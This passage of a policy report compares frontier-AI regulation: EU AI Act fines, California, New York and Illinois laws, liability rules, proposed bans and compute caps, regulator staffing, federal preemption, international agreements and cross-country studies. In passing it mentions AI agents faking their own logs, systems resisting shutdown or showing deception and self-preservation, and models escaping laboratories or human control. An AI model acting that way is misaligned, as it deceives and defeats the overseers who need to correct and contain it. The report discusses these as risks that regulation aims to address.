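The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for a provider of general-purpose models at 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fine applies only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but the official text applies the same 3% maximum to those breaches.

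California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Under the California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22757.15* (2025), the amount depends on severity, and penalties apply to broken promises, misleading statements and unreported incidents. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million late in the bill's progress, according to the California State Assembly. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

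Christoph calculates that 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion, which implies turnover of at least €300 billion a year. At that rate, the company earns:

€300 billion ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ €34 million an hour

The largest EU fine would equal about 11 days' revenue. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would equal less than two minutes' revenue, and the state would have to prove roughly 9,000 violations at that rate to reach a similar sum.

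For smaller companies the difference is less extreme. California's maximum penalty would equal about 17 hours' revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, the point at which SB 53's heavier duties begin. The EU's cap on fines is never lower than €15 million, which matters most for start-ups. One with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined three-quarters of it, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

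A fine deters a company only if it outweighs the gain from breaking the rule. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could earn an extra €20 million by skipping a month of promised tests. (These figures are invented.) California could take at most about €1 million for a single violation, so the company would come out ahead even if it was certain to be caught. The EU could take up to €300 million. If the company expected the maximum, the fine would deter it whenever the chance of being fined was above:

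€20 million ÷ €300 million ≈ 7%

Small penalties may work better than this calculation implies, because companies also care about bad publicity and losing customers, and a finding that a developer broke its own safety rules could help people who later sue it. But small penalties are weakest against a company that is racing a rival and willing to accept some embarrassment, which is the kind of company regulators should worry about most.

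### Liability for harm

These fines punish breaches of a rule, whereas liability law would make a developer compensate the people its model had harmed. Bengio and colleagues wanted that liability to include foreseeable harm from unpredictable systems.

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a victim showed that a company had been at fault, a court could also have presumed, in some cases, that the fault caused the system's harmful output. This would have helped victims because causation is one of the hardest things to prove in an AI case, since they can rarely see how a model works. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

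The EU's revised Product Liability Directive also covers some harms from AI, because it treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. A court can presume these points if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove.

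In the United States, state courts decide most liability cases under general rules on negligence and defective products. California has changed one of these rules much as the researchers asked. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

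A Rhode Island bill introduced in 2025 would have made developers of some models liable for certain injuries to non-users, even if the developer had taken care. An early version of California's SB 813 would instead have given developers a defence against some injury claims if a private body had certified their models. Certification could encourage good practice, but the defence would leave victims worse off if the certifying body had missed a problem.

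Liability has a practical advantage over detailed rules, because legislators don't have to know which precautions are best. A developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find out. The threat is weaker for extreme risks, since no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose a precaution costs $500 million and lowers the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. (The figures are again invented.) It is worth buying for society, because the expected saving is:

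0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

But a company worth $200 billion could lose at most its own value, so its expected saving is only:

0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million

It would do better financially to skip the precaution. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but insurers can't cover losses of this size either, and they would struggle to price a risk with no history. Liability is therefore most useful for serious but limited harms, such as a break-in by an AI agent, and is a poor substitute for a power to stop a model that might kill millions.

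### Proposals to ban or slow the most dangerous development

Two sets of proposals would go further than any enacted law.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. Casar has said that a priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

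Supporters of a ban can argue that recall and liability both come too late for a system able to evade human control. Stopping development at the precursors of dangerous abilities would leave a margin for those that tests miss. But it is hard to decide what counts as a precursor. Critics think the bill would cover systems that people already use, as the title of *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, indicates. An American ban would also not bind developers in China, and a long pause would delay medical and scientific benefits. Supporters could propose an international agreement that includes China, but it would require some way to check that everyone was complying.

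California's proposals are more gradual. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes two bills that legislators introduced on the first day of the new session in December. The state's attorney general and the advocacy groups Encode AI and Secure AI Project sponsor both bills.

California's AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would require developers to assess and address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, before they use a model internally or release it. The state would assign evaluators to large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders suspending a model's training, use or release. These orders would let California halt development, which the EU cannot do, and block a release, which no American state can do now.

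SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would require developers to publish monthly, independently verified reports showing how they divide their computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. The Office of Emergency Services could cap the share of computing power that goes to frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risk, and delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research.

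Suppose a developer uses 60,000 chips for research, 35,000 for customers and 5,000 for reducing risk. If the state required at least 20% of the chips to go to reducing risk, the developer would have to move 15,000 chips to that work. Bengio and colleagues similarly asked for one-third of research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but here the state would choose the figure and could enforce it.

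The main argument for acting now is that little time may remain. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of Secure AI Project, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. If an AI system can design a better successor in weeks, a law that requires quarterly reports will give officials little chance to respond. Some in the industry also want rules. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, wrote that in 2027 governments will need to define safe limits for AI development in law, and Microsoft has proposed graduated safeguards for AI systems that do AI research.

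The objections are mostly practical. A company could label much of its ordinary research as risk reduction, since work that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it more useful to customers. The rules on automated research could also slow safety work, because AI systems can help with it too. A strict cap might lead companies to move their research out of California, or leave them behind rivals that face no such limit. A proposed federal law could also override both bills.

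AB 1 seems more workable than SB 27, because an official can respond to a failed test without deciding how a company should divide its computing power. But an emergency power could repeat the faults of the June order unless the final text defines an emergency, limits how long a suspension can last and lets the developer challenge it quickly. SB 27's reports would be useful even without its caps, since officials can't tell how quickly AI is taking over AI research if only the companies know how much computing power they give it.

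## Regulators' expertise and jurisdiction

California's AB 1 would let the Office of Emergency Services, best known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes, suspend the training of a frontier model. The office could use that power well only if it had staff who could tell a dangerous test result from a harmless one. This is partly why Bengio and colleagues put well-funded expert institutions first on their list of recommendations.

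Publicity for the researchers' 2024 paper compared the American AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion, which is 670 times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, since the FDA oversees thousands of products and there are only a few dozen frontier models. But a training run of 10^26 operations can cost more than $100 million, so the institute's annual budget was less than a tenth of what a developer might spend on one model.

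### Six bodies with unequal powers

| Body | Legal basis | Staff or money | What it can require of developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | AI Act | Over 140 staff, about 40 of them in its AI Safety unit | Documents, access to models, safeguards, withdrawal of a model |
| California Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 | An existing agency with added duties | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use |
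| New office in New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act | Duties begin in January 2027 | Registration, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use |
| Illinois emergency management agency | Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Fees from large developers | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use, audit reports |
| CAISI (United States) | No statute gives it power over developers | $10 million a year for its predecessor in 2024 | Nothing |
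| AI Security Institute (UK) | No statute | £100 million at its start, over 150 staff by early 2025 | Nothing |

Outside the EU, expertise and legal authority mostly belong to different bodies. CAISI and the British institute have tested many frontier models but need developers' consent to do so. The three states have binding laws, but the agencies that receive the reports have no record of testing models.

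California divides the work further. The Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports, only the attorney general can sue, and the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions. An emergency services official who notices something odd in a report therefore has to persuade a lawyer in the attorney general's office that it matters. The emergency office has begun to hire specialists. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie study of SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and others, now works there.

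New York put its office in a more experienced agency, the Department of Financial Services. Since 2017 the department has required banks and insurers to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline that the RAISE Act sets for AI developers. Its staff know how to run a reporting system and fine large companies, but they know less about AI agents that fake their own logs, and the department would have to hire people with that expertise.

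The states will compete for those people with one another and with the developers. They could instead share a team of evaluators, because a large developer will file nearly the same documents in all three.

### Staffing at the EU AI Office

The EU has put authority and technical staff in the same office. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. She said the unit had more than 40 people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower count from late July.

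About 18 models were known to exceed the EU's compute threshold in May, so the unit has roughly two people for each. Its staff can't spend all their time examining models, because the office's other tasks include developing tests, drafting codes of practice and preparing guidelines, according to the European Commission's page *European AI Office*.

Fortune (2026) reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a later schedule, with about 40 posts becoming available during 2027. These would be split between the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance, which together employ 71 people. A panel of 60 independent scientists also supports the office.

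Even with the new posts, the two units would have about 111 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has long argued that the office is badly understaffed. He wanted at least 200 people in those two units alone, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Neither number comes from a calculation of how many hours an evaluation takes, so both are better read as opinions about how many staff are needed.

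Money has also been a problem. Transformer reports that the AI Office started with €46.5 million, less than half the British institute's £100 million, and that at least two AI Office staff moved to the British institute in 2025. Evaluators who care mainly about technical work may prefer an institute that only tests models. The AI Office's advantage is that its evaluators can demand access to a model.

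Recent amendments to the AI Act also add to the office's workload by making it the supervisor of many AI products built by the same company as the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. Christoph warned that this would strain the office's resources. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported that in November 2025, before legislators agreed the amendments, the office planned to hire 53 people for centralised enforcement and for a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out products under supervision. So an increase in total staff doesn't necessarily mean more people working on extreme risks.

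The AI Office promotes AI as well as regulating it, which is a less obvious weakness. Only two of its six units deal mainly with regulation or safety, and others support research, innovation and the use of AI in health care. The US Atomic Energy Commission likewise promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought promotion had weakened safety. AI Office officials who are supposed to help European AI companies grow may hesitate to recall those companies' models.

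The AI Office has acted fairly promptly so far, sending providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler treats the requests as a sign of active enforcement and says they were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", implied. The office's ability to find errors in developers' answers depends on its staff.

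The EU regulator's jurisdiction is also less certain than its powers suggest. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that The New York Times found it unclear whether the AI Act covered the Hugging Face attack, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. OpenAI probably still had to report the attack under the Code of Practice. But a regulator can't act quickly if it has to spend months establishing that it may investigate, even if it employs many engineers.

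### The federal campaign against state laws

American states face a more basic dispute about whether they should regulate frontier AI at all.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. He directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to publish a list of them and withhold some federal broadband money from the states that had them. He also directed his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state rules, which led to the White House recommendations of March 2026.

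A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, for example because it places an excessive burden on trade between states. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that set conditions for pork raised in other states. An AI company could still argue that rules on how it trains models affect activity in other states much more than rules on what it sells.

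The order does not seem to have discouraged the states already working on frontier laws. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its stricter law the following July. The threat of losing money may have had more effect on states that never introduced a bill, but this is hard to measure.

### How the equivalence clauses work

All three states prepared for a future federal standard. Their laws let a developer follow certain federal rules in place of the state's, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains.

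Suppose Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 48 hours. (No such law exists.) The clauses would work roughly as follows:

1. California's Office of Emergency Services decides whether the federal duty is substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. If so, it can designate the federal law.
2. A developer that wants to use the federal rule files a declaration with the state.
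3. From then on, an incident report that satisfies the federal law also satisfies California's.
4. If the developer misses the federal deadline, it breaks California law as well, and the state can penalise it.

In California and New York the clauses cover only incident reports. Illinois also accepts equivalent federal rules on safety frameworks and audits.

This arrangement addresses a common complaint about state laws, that companies have to do the same paperwork several times. It also gives the states some protection in court. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, or a court can find preemption implied because state and federal rules conflict. Morrison Foerster argues that the clauses make implied preemption less likely, since a developer can satisfy the state by obeying the federal rule. The clauses do not protect state laws from express preemption.

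The clauses have had little practical use so far because federal law doesn't require companies to report AI incidents. A voluntary scheme like the one in Trump's June order would be a poor substitute, since a company can't satisfy a reporting duty by following rules that don't require a report.

### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

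A document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. That means Congress would put similar duties into federal law, and state attorneys general could enforce them. Roll Call points out that the draft doesn't distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. The effect on state legislators is much the same, because they could no longer make their own state's law stricter.

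The line between developing a model and deploying it would probably lead to lawsuits. Suspending a model's training, as AB 1 would allow, clearly regulates development, but suspending its release seems closer to regulating deployment. A requirement to test a model before release could count as either, since developers test models to decide both how to train them and whether to sell them.

The table shows how the main needs would fare if Congress passed the draft as written.

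| Need | Likely gain | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Large developers anywhere in the country would need one | States could not set higher standards |
| Outside audits | Audits twice a year, compared with once a year in Illinois | Illinois's own audit rule |
| Oversight of internal use | A national duty to describe how the company manages the risk | State rules on AI that does AI research |
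| Whistleblower protection | A national standard | Freedom to extend California's narrow protection, if courts treat it as a rule on development |
| Facts about training data | None apparent | California's law requiring public summaries |
| Power to stop a model | None apparent | AB 1's power to suspend training |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per day | Illinois's $3 million for repeated violations |

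The figure of two audits a year comes from Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). As with the Illinois audits, the value of these audits would depend on whether the auditor could test the model or only read the company's documents.

A daily penalty would improve on California's penalty. A developer that ignored a safety rule for 90 days could owe $90 million under the draft, but possibly only $1 million in California, where the 90 days might count as a single violation. Still, $1 million a day is only about 0.1% of what Alphabet earns in a day.

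According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the draft would also extend a 2015 information-sharing law through fiscal year 2035. That law lets companies warn one another about cyber threats without risking antitrust liability. It could help when one developer discovers a flaw that AI agents at several other developers might exploit.

Illinois's first audits are not due until 2028, so if Congress passed the draft in early 2027, preemption could remove the state's audit requirement before anyone had learned whether it worked. States would get their powers back in early 2030, which would be too late to respond if recursive self-improvement begins as soon as some supporters of AB 1 fear.

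The draft met opposition within hours, including from House Democrats, and its sponsors never formally introduced it. In July, House members introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). That bill will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it by then. The sponsors of the broader draft would have to start again in the new Congress.

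### One national rule or several state experiments

A frontier model trained in one state usually goes on sale in every state on the same day, so there is little reason for its developer's safety duties to depend on where users live. Obernolte argues for a clear federal framework that protects Americans while keeping the country ahead in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

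The best argument for his position is that evaluators who can judge a model's ability to help with biological weapons are scarce, and some of the relevant facts are classified. A federal agency can obtain those facts from the intelligence services and test each model once, while a state agency would usually have to ask the federal government for help. The federal government also controls relations with other countries. The Constitution forbids states from making treaties, so California could not broker the kind of international agreement that Bengio and colleagues wanted.

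The first argument for state laws is that Congress hasn't passed anything. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions best able to make binding rules for frontier developers. If California had waited for Congress, no American law would require developers to publish a safety framework. State laws also survive a change of president, unlike the reporting duty in Biden's executive order.

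States can also try different rules and see which ones work. The Carnegie study argues that California's experience can give Congress evidence for a federal policy. This is a good argument, but New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, so the states have experimented less than the number of laws suggests. The useful comparisons will come from the few places where the laws differ. They could show whether a 72-hour deadline produces better reports than a 15-day one, and whether Illinois's auditors find violations that California missed.

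Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. His group had already argued that SB 53 was too weak to become the national standard. It wrote in 2025 that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quoted Governor Newsom's admission that the bill "does a little, not enough". The draft's audits would partly address this criticism, but not Carson's worry that Congress might choose the wrong rules and then stop the states from correcting them.

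Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was more positive about the draft. He praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said that a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts.

Most of the benefits of a national rule don't require preemption. Congress could set minimum duties that states could add to, and give CAISI the authority and money to test models. The equivalence clauses would already spare companies much of the duplicate reporting. States could still adopt conflicting rules, for instance if one required a company to publish a test result that another required it to keep secret. Congress could preempt only the rules that conflict.

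State enforcement is the draft's best feature. If a future administration lost interest in frontier safety, an attorney general in Illinois or California could still sue under the federal standard. But the power to sue doesn't give the attorney general anyone who can test a model.

### Agreements between countries

Bengio and colleagues hoped that international agreements would keep countries from competing to regulate lightly. Several international efforts now exist, but none legally requires a developer to test a frontier model, report an incident or stop development.

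The promises companies made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 are the most specific. Companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. No government can penalise a company for breaking this promise. The commitments influenced binding law indirectly, since three states later made safety frameworks compulsory. But legislators did not require companies to stop developing or deploying a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

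Governments cooperate on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members include the EU, the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Christoph says the network is developing shared approaches to evaluation and documentation. If members trusted one another's results, a small country could rely on a British test of a model's hacking skills instead of building its own laboratory. But the network can't require access to a model, and China is not a founding member.

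The United Nations has wider membership and less technical depth. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue between governments, first held in Geneva in July 2026. Neither can impose a duty on anyone. The panel summarises evidence on non-military AI but may not prescribe policy. It could help governments agree on the facts, as the UN's climate panel does, and they usually need to do that before they can agree on a treaty.

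China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and the agreement on it followed a year later. The proposal emphasised sharing the benefits of AI and aligning countries' development strategies, rules and technical standards. An agreement between states can commit its members to support an organisation, but a developer would have new duties only if its own government wrote them into law.

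The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, binds the countries that ratify it. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no specific rules for frontier models.

The EU AI Act is currently the closest thing to a binding international rule. It applies in 27 countries, but it covers foreign companies only while they sell there.

Finland and Norway have proposed an international body to monitor AI safety, with the support of 20 other countries. Uuk reports that the EU backs the idea and that Virkkunen will keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. On 12 November the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that, among other things, called for an international agreement on technologies important to global security, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European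 democracy and governance* (2026). The resolution does not bind the Commission or the United States.

American officials object that international regulation would slow innovation. They could also reasonably doubt that inspectors would detect a secret training run in China. Virkkunen replies that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on. This may persuade companies that sell to cautious customers, but it doesn't address the worry about a rival that cheats. Monitoring large data centres might reduce that worry.

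Sharing warnings would be much easier to agree on, because a country loses little by warning another of an attack. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier AI risks, and found wide gaps even in sharing warnings. Most countries had set up institutions, but fewer than 30% (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Countries were also clearly weak at exchanging risk information across borders. The assessment used public information, so it would have missed confidential arrangements between intelligence agencies.

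The Australian government learned of the breach of its Medicare portal only months later, so a modest agreement between governments would help. It could require each government to pass on, within a day or two, any report that a model developed in its territory had broken into a system in another country. It would not require limits on AI development or foreign inspectors. But governments could pass on only what they knew, so the United States would first need a law requiring developers to report such breaches.

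## How much of the list is law, country by country

Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, but people there use the same models and would suffer from the same disasters. Their governments can't license a foreign developer or inspect its laboratory, but many have written their own rules. Three studies have tried to count how much governments around the world have done. Their results seem inconsistent mostly because they counted different things.

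| | Published February 2025 | Published August 2026 | Published November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced by | Three researchers at MIT and Mila, a Canadian AI institute | Researchers at Arcadia Impact and The Future Society | An AI programme of the World Internet Conference |
| Sample | Seven jurisdictions, including China, the EU and the US | Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU | 24 countries, including China and the US |
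| What they scored | 15 goals for gathering evidence about AI | Legal and policy provisions in four areas | 22 indicators of readiness |
| Coding rule | Yes, partial or no, with proposals marked | Whether a provision exists, and whether it binds anyone | Five tiers, from S (highest) to D |
| Main result | Large gaps everywhere, smallest in the EU | 22% of provisions are in binding law | Institutions are ahead of testing, verification and accountability |

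### Seven jurisdictions in early 2025

Casper and colleagues checked each jurisdiction against the 15 goals they had proposed for process regulation. The EU fully met nine and partly met five. No jurisdiction had adopted the remaining goal, which was to let courts compare a developer's documents with its competitors'. Britain and Canada each met one goal, by having an AI institute.

These rows come closest to what Bengio and colleagues had asked for:

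| Goal | Brazil | Canada | China | EU | South Korea | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model registration | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partial, proposed |
| Internal risk assessments | Proposed | No | Partial | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outside risk assessments | No | No | Partial | Partial | Partial | No | No |
| Documented security measures | No | No | Partial | Yes | No | No | No |
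| Documented compute use | No | No | No | Partial | No | No | Partial, proposed |
| Documented shutdown procedures | Proposed | No | No | Partial | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Incident reporting | Proposed | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Casper and colleagues did not explain how they distinguished a full score from a partial one. They scored governments against their own proposals, so a low score means only that a country had not adopted those proposals.

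The American column now depends on whether state laws count. Casper and colleagues listed only federal measures, and by that measure the column has worsened, because the two proposed entries rested on a reporting rule that lapsed with President Biden's executive order. If California, New York and Illinois count, risk assessments, security measures, whistleblower protection and incident reporting move from "no" to at least "partial". Registration arguably does too, since New York has begun registering the companies its act covers, according to 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, an article in ZDNet Korea. From 2028, Illinois's audits could change the entry on outside assessments. No state law changes the entries on compute use and shutdown procedures.

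In the EU, the scores have changed less than what the law requires in practice. When Casper and colleagues entered "yes" for incident reporting, the duty on developers of general-purpose models had not yet taken effect. South Korea's law had passed but would not take effect for almost another year. Brazil's entries are still based on a bill that has not become law.

China's "no" on incident reporting is doubtful. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that Chinese regulations require it. The law may have changed, or the two groups may have had different incidents in mind.

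### Countries without a frontier developer

The August 2026 study is much more detailed. Schwab and colleagues chose places where, according to published estimates, no local company had trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. These include France and Canada, even though Mistral AI and Cohere build general-purpose models there. The sample isn't random, and the researchers chose it partly for the languages they could read.

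The researchers looked for provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They left out military rules and companies' voluntary commitments. They used Anthropic's Claude to help find many of the provisions, then checked each one against the original text. Outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

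Of the 382 provisions found, 85 (22%) were in binding law. The EU (26) and Brazil (18) together had more than half of these. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own.

The evaluation provisions had even less legal force. Only six of 136 were binding, and most of the 136 let an organisation assess itself. Only the EU and South Korea appear to impose a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Schwab and colleagues write in their summary that only the EU does, but in their detailed findings they also count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as such a duty.

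The 22% figure needs care because it is a share of provisions, so it depends on how much advice governments publish. Britain has 32 non-binding provisions in the data. If it had never published them, the share would have been:

85 ÷ (382 − 32) ≈ 24%

For extreme risks, it is more useful to know who has a legal duty than how many provisions exist. The number of provisions does not measure safety and reveals little about what developers must do. Brazil's binding rules cover courts, elections and crimes, and Britain's twelve cover online safety and criminal law.

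Governments without a frontier developer mostly use powers they already have over buyers and licensed firms. New South Wales, for example, requires its own agencies to ask whether an AI system would resist being shut down and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects the firms it licenses to have outside experts review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. A bank that ignores this guidance could lose its licence, though the guidance is not formally law.

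This approach is quick because the regulator already knows the firms, but it has the same limits as the older rules. A financial supervisor can't impose requirements on a developer it doesn't license. If its reporting rules cover only data breaches, outages and suspicious transactions, an AI failure that causes none of these may go unreported, however dangerous it was.

The rules also rarely address the worst outcomes. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions, but only 24 concerned what a system can do, as opposed to how people use it or what harm results. Just one dealt with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none with offensive hacking. Eleven jurisdictions had set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's AI Office could act on the results.

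Anton Leicht, a researcher whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks such countries should concentrate on how AI is used, because they have little hope of controlling how American and Chinese companies build it. Schwab and colleagues reply that most have already done so. Leicht's advice is reasonable for fraud or unfair lending, where the harm happens through a local business. It offers much less protection against a model that escapes from a laboratory abroad, which need not involve a local business.

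Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted broader laws that would put evaluation duties on developers, but none had passed by the end of July. 김 reports that Australia has since begun work on a law that would require risk assessments and incident reports. The mapping would have to change if that law passed, because Australia's existing binding rules cover only particular sectors.

### The weakest areas in 24 countries

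For the World Internet Conference's assessment, Qiao and colleagues used public information to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, then grouped the answers into 22 indicators. A country in either of the top two tiers on an indicator counted as having "relatively stable arrangements".

About two-thirds of the countries reached that level for setting standards, and about two-thirds for monitoring risks. They did much worse at preventing and handling failures:

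| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Controls on deployment, including suspending a system | About one-fifth |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About one-quarter |
| Clear legal responsibilities for developers, users and others | About one-quarter |
| Sharing warnings across borders and holding joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Permissions and traceability for AI agents | About one-third |
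| Adversarial testing and safety audits | Under 40% |
| Emergency response and review after an incident | About 40% |

Some of the scoring rules are strict. To reach the second tier on incident reporting, a country needs an official channel, a legal duty to report and a public record that officials have handled an actual incident. This rule comes close to measuring whether a law works in practice, which neither of the other studies covers.

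The indicator for laws and policies has generous rules. To reach the second tier, a country's legislature only has to have received an AI bill and a regulator to have opened an investigation into an AI product, such as a data protection authority's investigation of a chatbot. More than half the countries had "relatively stable arrangements" on this indicator, but that doesn't mean more than half have a binding law on frontier AI.

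The score for deployment controls has a similar weakness, because it counts an order to suspend or restrict a system over privacy as much as one over biological weapons. About five countries have rules for suspending a system and have suspended or restricted one since 2024, but fewer may be ready to stop a model over the extreme risks that worry researchers.

Staff of the conference and of three Chinese institutions wrote the report, and the contributors included people at Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei and European safety researchers. China was one of the countries they assessed. They did not publish overall scores or rankings, so they had one less reason to favour a country, and they published their rules in enough detail for others to check the results.

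### Britain and Japan, and why the counts disagree

Britain's standing depends on the measure used. It met one of the 15 goals in Casper and colleagues' table, but Schwab and colleagues found 44 provisions there, covering all four of their areas. Britain would probably do well on safety research under the World Internet Conference's rules, because it has a national institute with its own funding and published results.

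Most of the difference comes from the AI Security Institute, which had reported on more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025 but has no statutory powers. A study that counts expertise will therefore give Britain a lot of credit, while one that counts developers' duties will find almost none. The twelve binding provisions in the August data come from the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none places a duty on a model's developer. A British evaluation template calls only for companies to have procedures for reporting incidents, not to report them.

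Britain has met the need for a technically capable institution better than most countries, but it has left testing, reporting and audits voluntary. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues thought draft legislation might appear within a few months. Almost eighteen months later, Schwab and colleagues found no legal duty in force for testing, reporting or audits.

Japan is harder to classify. It has a law to promote AI, but Schwab and colleagues found no binding provision in their four areas. Its main requirements are in a 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI. Suppliers have to pass checks before release and again after a major update, and public bodies must report AI incidents to another part of the government. These requirements don't apply to developers that don't sell to the Japanese government.

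A study of legal texts may make Japan look more permissive than it is. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". But this is one expert's view, and customary obedience is a weak basis for controlling extreme risks. Nobody knows whether an American developer would withdraw a profitable model on a Japanese ministry's advice.

Kenya has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but it covers all four areas in Schwab and colleagues' summary table. Its entry for incident reporting is a promise, in a national strategy, to create a reporting channel. The table separates strategies from laws, but quoting only the number of areas covered could easily mislead readers about how much of the coverage is law.

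The choice of what to count also reflects a view of the risk. Casper and colleagues wanted goals that would be useful whatever the danger was, so they gave labels on AI-generated content the same weight as incident reporting, which someone worried mainly about pandemics would not do. Schwab and colleagues singled out weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and looked for prohibitions. One of them works at The Future Society, which helps lead a campaign for international red lines on AI. Qiao and colleagues included public understanding of AI and help for poorer countries, which matter more if the main problem is uneven preparation.

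None of the three included a separate score for white-box access or safety cases. Even a perfect score on all three would leave some of Bengio and colleagues' requests unmet.

### South Korea

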